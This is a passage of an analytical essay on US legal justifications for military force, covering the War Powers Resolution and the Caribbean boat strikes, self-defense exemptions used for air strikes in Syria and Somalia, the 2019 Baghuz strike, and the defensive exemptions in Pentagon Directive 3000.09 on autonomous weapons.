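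The military's treatment of survivors fits the official account poorly. On September 2, Admiral Frank Bradley ordered a second strike that killed people who had survived the first. He had asked a military lawyer for advice beforehand, according to *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025). Even in war, shipwrecked fighters are not lawful targets unless they keep fighting. After a later strike, the military rescued two survivors and the United States sent them home. It could have held them if they were enemy fighters or tried them if they were smugglers, but either course might have brought the government's legal theory before a judge.

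### Trafficking as an armed attack

Trump defended the first strike two days later in the White House's *Letter Informing Congress of Action Taken Consistent with the War Powers Resolution* (2025). He wrote that drug cartels kill tens of thousands of Americans a year and have "paramilitary capabilities", and that some states in the region are unable or unwilling to stop them. He concluded that the United States had to use force "in self-defense". By early October the administration had told Congress that the cartels' actions, taken together, were an armed attack, and that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with them, the legal term for a war between a state and an armed group.

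The second claim matters because in an armed conflict a state may kill enemy fighters who pose no threat at the time, as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump 'determined' the US is now in a war with drug cartels* (2025) explains. In peacetime, killing a suspected smuggler who threatens nobody is murder. The State Department later made a similar argument about Iran, saying that an existing conflict removed the need to show a new attack.

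The same article quotes Geoffrey Corn, formerly the US Army's senior adviser on the law of war, who objects that selling a dangerous product is different from an armed attack. Corn does not generally take a narrow view of self-defense, and he has defended the war on Iran. Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara (2026), in *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful*, call the strikes an unlawful expansion of military force into law enforcement. The terrorist designation also does little to help the government. An analysis on the website of Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, points out that designating a group does not authorize force against it, although many officials think it does.

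The best reply begins with the UN Charter, which does not define an armed attack. Since September 11, 2001, many states have accepted that an armed group can commit one, and American presidents of both parties have sought wider authority to fight such groups, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* notes. Drugs kill many times more Americans every year than the 2001 attacks did. If a foreign group killed that many people by poisoning reservoirs, few would insist that only the police could respond. Decades of arrests and seizures have not stopped the drug trade, and the cartels fight governments with military weapons.

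The number of deaths drugs cause does not make smuggling them an attack. Unlike a poisoner, a drug dealer wants customers to live and keep buying, and the deaths come only after further sales and choices. The cartels' armed violence falls mainly on people in Latin America. Governments there could ask for help in collective self-defense, but Trump's letter mentions no such request. His theory would also be dangerous if other countries used it. Mexico could call the smuggling of American guns to its cartels an armed attack, decide that Washington was unwilling to stop it, and bomb the smugglers in Texas.

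The strikes also do not clearly meet the necessity requirement for self-defense. The Coast Guard has long stopped similar boats and arrested their crews, and the rescue of survivors shows that American forces could reach some of the people they had just bombed. The military has not said what drugs most of the boats carried, so it has not connected the strikes to the drug deaths that are supposed to justify them.

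The claim is therefore very expansive, but it is less clear whether it is also a pretext. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, issued its opinion on September 5, three days after the first strike, but lawyers often give advice before they finish writing it down. Some suspected that the real aim was to pressure Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces captured him in January 2026, but the strikes have continued for eleven months since then, so stopping the boats seems to have been an aim in itself.

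### The 60-day clock

The War Powers Resolution requires a president to report "hostilities" to Congress within 48 hours and limits them to 60 days after that report unless Congress authorizes them. Trump's letter to Congress was dated September 4, 2025, so the deadline was November 3. According to Townhall, Senator Tom Cotton defended the strikes in October as lawful partly because they had lasted less than 60 days.

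Just before the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a few lawmakers that the law did not apply to the strikes, as Lyngaas reported in *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn't need its approval for military strikes*. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* (2025) quotes at length a senior official's explanation to the press. The official said the law covers only operations that put American service members "in harm's way", and that these strikes did "not rise to the level of 'hostilities'" because they came largely from drones, launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone.

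By November 2 the military had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. About four-fifths of the strikes and three-quarters of the deaths have come since the deadline.

The argument has some support in the text, which refers to introducing forces "into hostilities" and to their safety. *Bomb Away Mr. President*, an essay on the 2011 air war in Libya, suggests that forces dropping bombs without taking fire are "above" hostilities rather than in them. In 1975, government lawyers told Congress that they understood "hostilities" to mean that US units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile forces, and the boats' crews have not exchanged fire with anyone.

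Brian Finucane, the former State Department lawyer who also criticized the legal case for the Iran war, gives the fullest rebuttal in Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*. The House committee that drafted the resolution chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because it considered the term broader, and in its report it counted confrontations in which nobody had yet fired as hostilities. Congress was also reacting to President Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, so it is hard to believe it meant to exclude air strikes. Later presidents, including Trump in his first term, reported missile strikes as hostilities even when American forces were in little danger.

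The later reports are weaker evidence than the drafting history, because the operations they covered ended well within 60 days and no president had a reason to dispute the label. Cambodia is also an imperfect precedent, because American crews flew over the targets. But the 1975 definition came from the executive branch, which the law was meant to restrain, two years after Congress passed the law over a veto.

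Trump's letter is another problem for the argument. He called it "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution without naming a subsection. Lawfare describes this wording as a familiar dodge that lets an administration say later that it was filing a kind of report that doesn't start the clock. But those reports concern troops equipped for combat who enter a foreign country or reinforce those already there, and the September 2 strike took place outside any country's territorial waters. The administration can still say that it reported the strike as a courtesy.

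### What Obama's lawyers argued about Libya

The Obama administration had also read "hostilities" narrowly, to continue air strikes in Libya beyond 60 days in 2011. Its lawyers disagreed about this reading, and the OLC opposed it. Savage explains in *Republicans and the Myth* that the administration relied on it because Congress seemed unable or unwilling to authorize the strikes, and Obama and his lawyers did not want to be the first administration to call the time limit unconstitutional.

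Harold Koh, the State Department's Legal Adviser, defended the decision before the Senate (Koh, 2011, *Libya and War Powers*). He relied on four factors together and warned that if any had been missing, "a different legal conclusion might have been drawn".

| Koh's factor | Libya, 2011 | Boat strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited mission | Supporting role in a NATO operation authorized by the Security Council | American campaign without Council authorization; Trump wrote that its scope and duration were unknown |
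| Limited risk to US forces | No casualties and no ground troops | Almost none, by the official account |
| Limited risk of escalation | Little chance of a ground war | Military build-up near Venezuela, then the raid that captured its president |
| Limited means | Occasional strikes, with allies flying most of the missions | Small strikes, but 74 of them in 15 months |

Of Koh's four factors, only the low risk to US forces is clearly present in the boat strikes, though limited means arguably is too. The official's statement treats one factor as the whole test. The campaign has also spread to land. In June 2026 the US military killed the leader of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, inside Venezuela. *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela* (Bridgeman, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) examines the attack.

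The Senate Foreign Relations Committee disagreed even with Koh's more careful argument, approving a text that declared the Libya operations, including the drone strikes, to be hostilities. Koh had asked the same committee to authorize the operation, whereas Gaiser told Congress that Trump did not need its approval.

### Self-defense without danger

A strike can be self-defense even when none of the attacking country's own forces are at risk. For example, a drone crew that destroys a rocket launcher aimed at a city is defending the people there, even if the crew is safe. The administration can similarly argue that the boat strikes protect Americans at home rather than the sailors who launch the drones.

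The official's statement rules out unit self-defense, since a boat that cannot endanger American forces is not about to attack them. The administration has conceded only that its targets posed no immediate threat to its own personnel, though Reason's *Trump Administration Insists Blowing Up Boats Is Not 'Hostilities'* argues that it has conceded they posed no immediate threat at all. But drugs on a boat are not an immediate threat to people ashore either, because they must first land, change hands and reach a user. To justify killing the crew on the spot, the government therefore needs its claim of an armed conflict.

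The claim that the United States is in an armed conflict is much harder to reconcile with the denial of hostilities. A war between a state and an armed group requires sustained fighting between organized sides. To avoid the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution, the administration stresses that the boats cannot fight back, but this is also good evidence that there is no such war. The administration could reply that "hostilities" in the Resolution has its own meaning, centered on danger to US troops. That reading is possible, but the law would then not apply to an armed conflict the president himself has declared, even though Congress chose a broader term than "armed conflict."

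The War Powers Resolution has its own narrow defensive exemption. It recognizes that a president may act without permission in an emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces (Defense One, 2026). However, an armed attack suspends the deadline only if it leaves Congress unable to meet. No attack kept Congress from meeting in the autumn of 2025, so the supposed attack by the cartels could not suspend the deadline, and the administration needed a different argument.

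Officials may also have considered the opposite argument, that danger to US forces takes an incident outside the law. In January 2024, during the American strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, a speaker on a Lawfare podcast (2024) reported hearing that the Biden administration might tell Congress that incidents of "unit self-defense" were not hostilities. A government that accepted both this argument and the one for the boat strikes, which relies on the absence of danger to US forces, would count few operations as hostilities. The argument for the boat strikes also covers more operations as armed forces replace crews with drones, although a drone strike can start a war as easily as a strike by a bomber.

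### Votes and a secret opinion

Congress has not stopped the strikes, though Senate votes have been close. On October 8, 2025, the Senate rejected a resolution against them by 51 votes to 48. Two Republicans supported the resolution, and NOTUS reports that one of them, Rand Paul, asked whether it was too much to want to know the names of the people the military kills. The White House had indicated that Trump would veto the measure (Newsday). In November, a resolution on Venezuela failed by 49 votes to 51 (News From The States).

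The House rejected two more resolutions on December 17. One, on military action against Venezuela, failed 211 to 213, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Blocks Limits on Strikes Against Venezuela for Second Time* (2025). The other, which would have ended hostilities with any group in the Western Hemisphere that the president had designated as terrorist, failed 210 to 216, according to Truthout. Even if the second had passed, it might not have worked, because it relied on a procedure that bypasses the president's signature, which many lawyers have considered unconstitutional since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling. Finucane also warns that an administration could dismiss any order to end "hostilities" by saying that there are none.

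The OLC's opinion remains secret, although some members of Congress have read it and criticized its reasoning. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other groups sued for its release. On September 30, 2026, Judge Engelmayer ruled that the government had adopted the opinion as its "working law", which removed two of the government's grounds for secrecy. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) quotes a statement that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy governing the boat strikes".

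The judge left open whether the opinion is protected as confidential advice to the president, and ordered the government to tell him who had seen it. On October 27 he refused the government's request to withdraw that order, calling its arguments "baseless". In late November the ACLU was still asking him to reject the government's remaining secrecy claims, according to Kalmbacher (2026), in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*. These rulings concern only whether the public may read the opinion, not whether the strikes are lawful.

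Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026) that Congress could end the strikes through the annual defense authorization act. The act could name the boat strikes directly, so nobody would have to agree on what "hostilities" means.

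## US self-defense strikes in Syria and Somalia that avoided stricter approval

President Trump's lawyers had to defend the boat strikes to Congress. In Syria and Somalia, self-defense was a more routine claim that let American officers bomb without the approval that the military or the White House otherwise required. Nobody had to change the rules, because they already exempted self-defense. These strikes are therefore the closest real-world match to a defensive exemption in an engagement cap.

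### Two routes to an air strike

During the war against the Islamic State group in Syria and Iraq, from 2014 to 2019, analysts and lawyers normally reviewed American air strikes beforehand. *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) describes the process. For a planned or "deliberate" strike, officers typically take between 24 hours and ten days to choose and vet a target. They use computer models, field tests and data from past strikes to estimate the harm to civilians, and the more harm they expect, the more senior the commander who must approve. If a target turns up unexpectedly, they can order a "dynamic" strike, which shortens the same steps and may take only minutes.

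A self-defense strike skips this process. Troops who face a hostile act or hostile intent can call in aircraft directly, and the military's targeting manual does not explicitly cover what they do. The reason for the exemption is plain enough. In February 2018, about 40 American special operators near Deir al-Zour in Syria came under attack by some 500 pro-government fighters and Russian mercenaries. Air strikes killed 200 to 300 of the attackers, and no Americans died. (Even then, the orders appear to have gone through the air operations center in Qatar, which was supposed to direct the air war.)

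The two routes overlap when local allies are in danger. The targeting manual has historically treated a threat to friendly forces as grounds for a dynamic strike, with shortened vetting. But the standing rules of engagement also allow collective self-defense of designated partner forces, with no vetting. An American officer who got a call for help from a Syrian militia could therefore take either route, though self-defense was much faster.

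### The 80 percent figure

Task Force 9, a secret special operations unit, ran American ground operations in Syria and called in air strikes for Kurdish and Arab militias. By late 2018 it was claiming self-defense for about 80 percent of the strikes it called in, according to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021). Yet its soldiers mostly advised and were usually well behind the front lines.

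The figure comes from one unnamed Air Force officer who had reviewed the strikes, according to a fuller text of the story that The Irish Times ran as *US covered up devastating air strike in Syria in 2019*. The shorter version doesn't mention the officer. Waldman and Paradis repeat the figure as a share of all US sorties, which is a much bigger claim than the officer made.

Even if the 80 percent figure is accurate, it can't show how many of the self-defense labels were false. Local militias did most of the ground fighting, and militias often come under fire when they attack. The rules let Americans defend them, so many of the strikes could have fit the label. The story also gives no figure for earlier years or other units, so the 80 percent alone does not show that the task force relabeled strikes to avoid vetting.

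The better evidence for that comes from people who worked with the task force and spoke to reporters. Its strike cell, called Talon Anvil, sometimes had fewer than 20 members, and a sergeant often led the shift. Stars and Stripes (2021) summarizes a second *Times* investigation, in which officials said that the cell had improperly claimed self-defense on many missions, even when the targets were far from the fighting. Dave Philipps, one of the *Times* reporters, said in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria* that the cell began to call most of its strikes self-defense because commanders on the vetted route said "no" or "wait" too often for its liking.

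If Philipps is right about the motive, many of those claims were pretexts. But the *Times* relied on four anonymous officials for its account of the cell, and several current and former senior special operations officers denied any widespread carelessness about civilians.

Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force sergeant who used to direct such strikes, defends the cells in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He says distance from the front "just didn't matter" under the rules, because gun trucks closing in on friendly troops are a threat even when they are miles away, as is an artillery piece within range. The *Times* had reported that the task force's reading of hostile intent could cover a car driving miles from friendly forces. Bryant replies that a car alone would never qualify without further evidence, such as intercepted calls or intelligence on the passengers.

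Bryant is right about distance, since the artillery piece is a fair target for anyone defending the troops it can hit. He is much less convincing when he also counts as self-defense a strike on an enemy commander who has attacked before and is coordinating more attacks. That describes almost any enemy commander, and there will often be time to vet the strike. Bryant also contrasts self-defense with approvals that take hours, days or weeks, but he leaves out dynamic strikes, which are meant for cases that can't wait hours.

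### How hostile intent came to cover so much

Much of this stretching of self-defense began in Iraq and Afghanistan. *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (Gaston, 2019) draws on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, commanders and military lawyers from the United States and other NATO countries. American troops had read hostile intent into digging in the ground (perhaps to plant a bomb), using a cell phone near a convoy, and running away from an attack. A German commander said the Americans he served with saw a clear case of hostile intent when aircraft spotted a known bomb maker several days' drive from any international troops.

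Part of the cause was a change in the standing rules, whose 2005 edition was the first to say that "imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate". The military lawyer Eric Montalvo, whom Gaston cites, traces this line to the National Security Strategy of 2002. The strategy's argument was for striking hostile governments early, but once carried into the rules it also gave patrols and aircrews more room to fire. One lawyer who had advised troops in both wars summed up the practice as "if you're convinced they're a threat, then it's imminent".

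The proportionality rule was loose as well. The US interprets it as allowing a unit to use whatever force it needs to end the threat, including force from aircraft in the area. A unit threatened by a man with a rifle could therefore call in an air strike. French military lawyers told Gaston that "troops in contact", the phrase for a unit under attack or immediate threat, worked like a magic word for getting air strikes.

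Some of these judgments were made honestly but had disastrous results. In February 2010, a drone crew in Afghanistan decided that a convoy was maneuvering to attack American troops and that its movements showed hostile intent. The resulting strike hit vehicles carrying only civilians.

### Baghuz, March 18, 2019

By March 2019, Islamic State held about a square mile of farmland beside the Euphrates at Baghuz, in eastern Syria. Thousands of women and children were there with the fighters, some against their will.

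Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021) reproduces, with critical notes, a statement by US Central Command, which oversaw the air war. According to the statement, up to 200 fighters attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), the main militia allied with the United States, at about 4 a.m. on March 18. The SDF suffered more than 30 casualties. After six hours and dozens of air strikes, most American aircraft had used up their weapons and left.

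Shortly after 10 a.m., SDF fighters reported that their position was in danger of being overrun and asked for air strikes. The SDF said there were no civilians in the area, and the nearest American special operations troops said they could see none. The task force had one drone overhead, which was out of missiles and had only a standard-definition camera, and its operators could not make out any civilians either. The American ground commander ordered an F-15E to bomb, and the strike was logged as self-defense.

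A second drone was filming the same ground in high definition and sending the pictures to the operations center in Qatar. Analysts there saw a crowd of women and children against the riverbank. They did not know that a strike was coming, because the task force worked in such secrecy, and Central Command says the task force did not know about the second drone. After the first bomb fell, one analyst wrote in the chat: "We just dropped on 50 women and children." About five minutes later the jet dropped two more bombs, on people fleeing the site, according to the *Times* account. The attack lasted twelve minutes. (Central Command first said that two of the bombs weighed 2,000 pounds, then corrected this to three 500-pound bombs.)

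The two sides disagree most about whom the bombs hit. Central Command said they killed at least 16 fighters who were taking part in attacks. Three people who watched the high-definition footage told the *Times* they saw two or three men with rifles wandering near the crowd, not fighting anyone. Both accounts could be partly true, because the *Times* also reports that the task force's drone had followed a group of fighters through the camp to where the families sheltered. The men may have come from the battle but not been fighting when the first bomb landed.

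The military first estimated that about 70 people had died. In 2021 Central Command gave a total of 80: the 16 fighters, four civilians and about 60 people whom investigators could not classify, because the footage showed several armed women and at least one armed child. Central Command thought that most of the dead were probably combatants, but that more than four civilians had very likely died. Gene Tate, who studied the footage for the Pentagon's inspector general, saw about two people with weapons. Public evidence neither supports Central Command's view of the 60 unclassified people nor proves that all of them were civilians.

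### The log and the Army's review

Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, the Air Force lawyer on duty in Qatar, ordered the aircrews to save their video and reported a possible war crime. He later told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a unit had put false entries in the strike log to cover up such incidents, and that senior officers had "intentionally and systematically circumvented the deliberate strike process". If someone did add details to the log to justify a self-defense strike, they created a pretext after the fact, whatever the commander believed when he gave the order.

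The unit that ordered the strike made the only immediate assessment and found the strike lawful. In October 2019 the task force sent its findings to the command in Baghdad, which never reviewed them or closed the case. The Pentagon's reports to Congress did not include the deaths. Tate could not find the footage from the task force's own drone. He says his office forced him out for complaining. The New York Times reports that the office disputes his account and says it alerted the proper authorities at Central Command soon after the first complaint.

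After the *Times* story, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new review under General Michael Garrett, whose team of 20 studied 124 documents and 29 hours of video. Garrett cleared the commander in his public summary, U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022). He found that the commander had validated a hostile act or intent, had repeatedly heard that there were no civilians in the strike areas, and had acted within "Presidentially-authorized defensive ROE" (rules of engagement). He also found that the commander, through no fault of his own, had relied on data that was "not fully accurate". Garrett criticized late and incomplete reporting at several levels of command but found no evidence that anyone had tried to hide anything.

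Critics could do little to check these findings because the full report is classified. Human Rights Watch's *US: Flawed Military Review of Civilian Casualties in Syria* (2022) says there is no sign that the reviewers spoke to anyone outside the US military, and that they apparently counted every adult man as a combatant.

Garrett saw far more of the evidence than the reporters did, and his finding that the SDF was under attack and asked for help is believable. On that basis, the Baghuz strike looks like a mistake about who was being bombed, made while defending partners in real danger, so it is a poor example of a false claim of self-defense. Korsak's charge about the log is more serious, but nobody outside the government can check it.

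Baghuz is a much better example of how a defensive exemption can do harm even when everyone acts in good faith. People in Qatar were watching video that should have stopped the strike, and the vetting process would probably have included them. The exemption removed that check even though there was time to ask them, at least before the later bombs. The military's investigators recommended high-definition video for similar strikes and a check for other surveillance aircraft nearby, and Central Command adopted both. Just Security points out that this amounts to admitting that such precautions are feasible even in self-defense.

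### Somalia: the training camp, 2016

In Somalia, the stricter approval came from the White House. President Obama's 2013 rules for strikes outside conventional war zones required senior officials from several agencies to vet each proposed strike. The target had to threaten Americans, and there had to be near-certainty that no civilians would die (Common Dreams, 2017).

On March 5, 2016, American drones and jets hit a training camp of al-Shabab, an Islamist insurgent group, and killed an estimated 150 people. The reporter Charlie Savage asked the Pentagon whether it now considered the group a target under the 2001 law authorizing force against those behind the September 11 attacks. The Pentagon replied in its *Shabab DOD Statement* (2016) that the law still covered only a limited number of people in Somalia. It said it had carried out the strike, like three others in 2015, "in the tactical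 defense" of American troops and their African Union partners. The Pentagon's acting general counsel, Robert Taylor, said intelligence pointed to an imminent threat and that this was the "last, best opportunity" to stop it.

Taylor again used the last-window argument, this time for a tactical strike. The people in the camp had not begun an attack, and outsiders who have not seen the intelligence cannot tell whether they were about to set out or were only gathered in one place. The claim is expansive at the least, because Taylor's phrase would fit almost any large gathering of enemy fighters, who are always harder to hit once they disperse.

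The Pentagon's statement concerns the 2001 law, so it doesn't establish whether the White House vetted the strike. *Obama Expands War With Al Qaeda to Include Shabab in Somalia*, a *Times* story reposted by Horn Diplomat that November, reported that over the past year the military had "routinely invoked a built-in exception" to the 2013 presidential rules for self-defense, even to help partners when no American was at direct risk. By then the administration had also decided that the 2001 law did cover al-Shabab. In March 2017, President Trump declared southern Somalia an area of active hostilities, which lifted the 2013 rules there and left commanders with less need of the exception. Good Morning America reported that the military could now carry out strikes with only "reasonable certainty" of sparing civilians.

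### Somalia: the strikes of July 2021

The exception mattered again under President Biden. On his first day in office, he required the military and the CIA to get White House permission for strikes outside conventional war zones. The White House then rejected a handful of requests to strike al-Shabab because they did not meet the new standards, according to a news report reposted on RallyPoint.

On July 20, 2021, General Stephen Townsend, the head of US Africa Command, authorized a drone strike on al-Shabab fighters who were in combat near Galkayo with the Danab, a US-trained Somali commando force. The strike was the first in Somalia in six months. U.S. Africa Command (2021) said it had used its "collective self-defense authority". No American troops were with the Danab, since Trump had moved most US troops out of Somalia and the Danab's advisers were working remotely. Pentagon spokeswoman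 Cindi King said Townsend did not need White House approval.

Three days later, the US carried out a second drone strike near Qeycad, again with no American forces on the ground, SpaceWar reports. Another strike followed near Cammaara on August 24, which U.S. Africa Command also called collective self-defense. Common Dreams (2021) quotes a critic of the first strike who asked, "Is this somehow to get around new restrictions on drone strikes?" Representative Ilhan Omar (2021) made a similar point in a letter to Biden, noting that the White House had refused other strikes and that "collective self-defense" has variable meanings in law.

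The July 20 strike is easier to defend than the one on the training camp, because the partner force was already fighting. It is still reasonable to suspect that the command used the self-defense label to avoid stricter approval, since its requests for other strikes kept getting refused and this was the one kind it could approve itself.

King also said that Townsend's authority came from Article 51 of the UN Charter, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *AFRICOM Strikes Somalia*. The United States hardly needed Article 51 under international law, because the Somali government had coordinated the strike with the Americans, and a government may invite foreign help against rebels on its own territory. The self-defense label mattered mainly in Washington, where it determined who had to approve the strike.

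Extending the exemption to partners makes it much wider, because commanders have a say in who counts as a partner and partners that go on raids usually draw fire. American drones can then join in to defend them. A commander who trains a local force and advises it on its raids can therefore help create the emergency that lets him strike without asking permission. Nothing public suggests that Townsend planned this in July 2021. But Gaston cites Colonel Gary Corn, a military lawyer, on a practice called "baited self-defense", in which troops drew insurgents out so that they could fire on them under the self-defense rules.

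Biden kept the self-defense exemption when he replaced his temporary limits on strikes with permanent ones. The permanent limits required presidential approval for strikes outside Iraq and Syria, except in defense of American or partner forces, according to the Antiwar.com report *US Launches Another Airstrike in Somalia, Says Two Al-Shabaab Fighters Killed*.

### Audits after strikes

Waldman and Paradis would keep the self-defense route because troops sometimes need it, but they worry that nothing discourages units from using it for every strike. The main check is the chance that a strike goes badly enough to trigger a war crimes investigation, which they think is too unlikely to deter anyone.

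They propose an automatic, independent audit of every strike that skips the normal process. The more of the process a unit skipped, the more demanding the audit would be. Because the audit comes after the strike, it would not delay an officer in real danger, but an officer tempted to misuse the self-defense label would know that someone would check. Their precedent is an Israeli Supreme Court ruling that required an independent and thorough investigation after each targeted killing. Over time, audits would also show which partner forces give reliable information.

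This seems a good idea, but the auditors must be independent, because the people who first judged the Baghuz strike had also ordered it. The auditors would also need recordings. The research group RAND found that the military's casualty investigators got much less video of self-defense strikes than of planned ones, and two of the *Times*'s sources said that Talon Anvil's members regularly turned drone cameras away at key moments. Missing video would itself have to count as a failure, or units could pass the audit by recording nothing.

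Audits would do less to fix loose rules. CIA officers had complained that in about ten incidents the task force hit targets knowing that civilians would die. A former task force officer who read the inspector general's report said it found every strike legal. Garrett likewise found that the Baghuz commander had followed his rules of engagement. If hostile intent includes a threat that may be days away, an auditor who asks only whether a commander could reasonably see hostile intent will approve most strikes. Auditors could more usefully ask whether there was time for a dynamic strike, which they could often determine from timestamps.

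### What became of the Pentagon's reforms

In January 2022 Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. Waldman and Paradis complained that his memo dealt mostly with what happens after a strike and did nothing to close the self-defense gap. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the resulting program did call for more work before an attack, including real-time mapping of where civilians are.

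The Trump administration's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ended the civilian-protection program in 2025 against the advice of senior officers, as Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. The Pentagon cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to Turse (2026) in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Losing the database could hinder future audits, because a single strike log can look reasonable even when a few hundred read together would not.

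Members of Congress have warned that the cuts may be illegal (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, not counting anyone killed in the boat strikes (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*). By August 2026, the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the program. The next month, the United States sent no delegation to a NATO meeting of a civilian-protection group it had helped found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

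Current and former national security staff also told Allam that the administration had lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and widened the categories of people the military may target. Commanders have less reason to call a strike self-defense if they can easily get an ordinary strike approved. If the share of self-defense strikes has fallen since Task Force 9's time, that could just be a result of the looser approval rules.

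## Defensive exemptions in the Pentagon's directive and in treaty proposals

In Syria and Somalia, American officers who called a strike self-defense could skip the usual approval for it. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, also exempts defensive uses from its approval rules, but at a much earlier stage, when the department decides which autonomous weapons to develop and field. Its drafters therefore had to define defensive use of an autonomous weapon. The directive contains no engagement cap, but anyone who wrote one would also need such a definition. Some treaty drafters have tried their own definitions, while the Red Cross proposes limits that do not depend on whether a weapon is defensive.

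### What exempt weapons skip

The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The officials must verify, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will keep to the time and area its operators intend, and that its design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target.

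Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. Two need not be defensive: semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment. The other two are defensive. A local-defense clause exempts weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles with people in them, and a drone clause, added in 2023, exempts weapons that protect vehicles and vessels with nobody on board.

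Exempt weapons skip only the senior review, which is done by officials outside the service that wants the weapon. The armed services must still test exempt weapons under realistic conditions and have lawyers review them, and whoever uses them must still obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. If an exempt weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or get more input from them.

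### The local-defense clause, phrase by phrase

The clause applies to "operator-supervised" weapons, which the directive defines as weapons designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This design requirement does not guarantee that somebody is watching at a given moment, or that the operator has time to think about each target.

The weapon must select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, reviewed the new text line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He gives aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles as examples of materiel. Aircraft and vehicles may have people inside. A weapon that shoots down a crewed bomber has engaged a materiel target, even though it kills the crew.

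To qualify for the exemption in the Pentagon's directive, a weapon must be used for "local defense", which the directive does not define, and "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". On a natural reading, this requires an attack that is already under way, so signs of hostile intent would not be enough. Several states at the Security Council demanded much the same of Israel after it bombed the Osirak reactor. "Intercept" also suggests stopping an incoming attack, which would exclude bombing the airfield it came from. The attack must be either too fast or too large for people to handle target by target, since otherwise there is little reason to let a machine choose the targets.

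Finally, the clause applies only when there are people to protect. It covers the "static defense" of installations with personnel and the defense of ships, vehicles or aircraft with personnel on board.

In this clause, "defensive" describes a purpose, which the drafters narrowed by target and place. They did not sort weapons into defensive and offensive models, which would have been hard because many ship and ground launchers can fire at an incoming missile or at a distant aircraft that threatens nobody. Since the exemption depends on intended use, the directive also forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in other ways without specific approval.

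### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The table compares the current text with its predecessor, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised", with "operator" defined as a person |
| Targets | Anything except humans | "Materiel targets" |
| What the weapon may defend | Manned installations and platforms | Installations and platforms with people, plus deployed drones and robotic vehicles and vessels |
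| Kind of attack | Time-critical or saturation | The same where people are present; any kind against drones |
| Position of the weapon | With the people it defends | With them, or elsewhere on a network |

Scharre regards the changes to supervision and targets as matters of wording. The change in where the weapon may be is more substantial. According to Scharre, the 2012 text required an exempt weapon to be in the same place as the people it defended, so that they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text lets the weapon be elsewhere, so a launcher on one hill can protect a base on another.

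There is a sound military reason for this, since the best place from which to stop a missile may be well in front of its target, and it makes little sense to require a senior review just because the launcher is a few miles away. But a distant operator supervises through a data link, and an enemy planning a saturation attack will try to jam it. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but has no specific rule for what an exempt weapon must do when it loses contact with its operator. The 2012 text barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from starting to pick their own targets if communications failed. The 2023 text drops that sentence. This changes little for semi-autonomous weapons, because one designed with an autonomous mode no longer qualifies as semi-autonomous for the exemption. A similar rule would have been useful for supervised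 weapons that defend a position from afar.

### Drones that defend themselves

The drone clause exempts supervised weapons that attack equipment in order to protect "operationally deployed" drones and robotic vehicles or vessels. It does not mention local defense, or time-critical or saturation attacks. Scharre notes the omission but does not explain it. He also says the old directive required senior approval to put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis, the Navy's ship-defense system, on an uncrewed vessel, and the new one does not.

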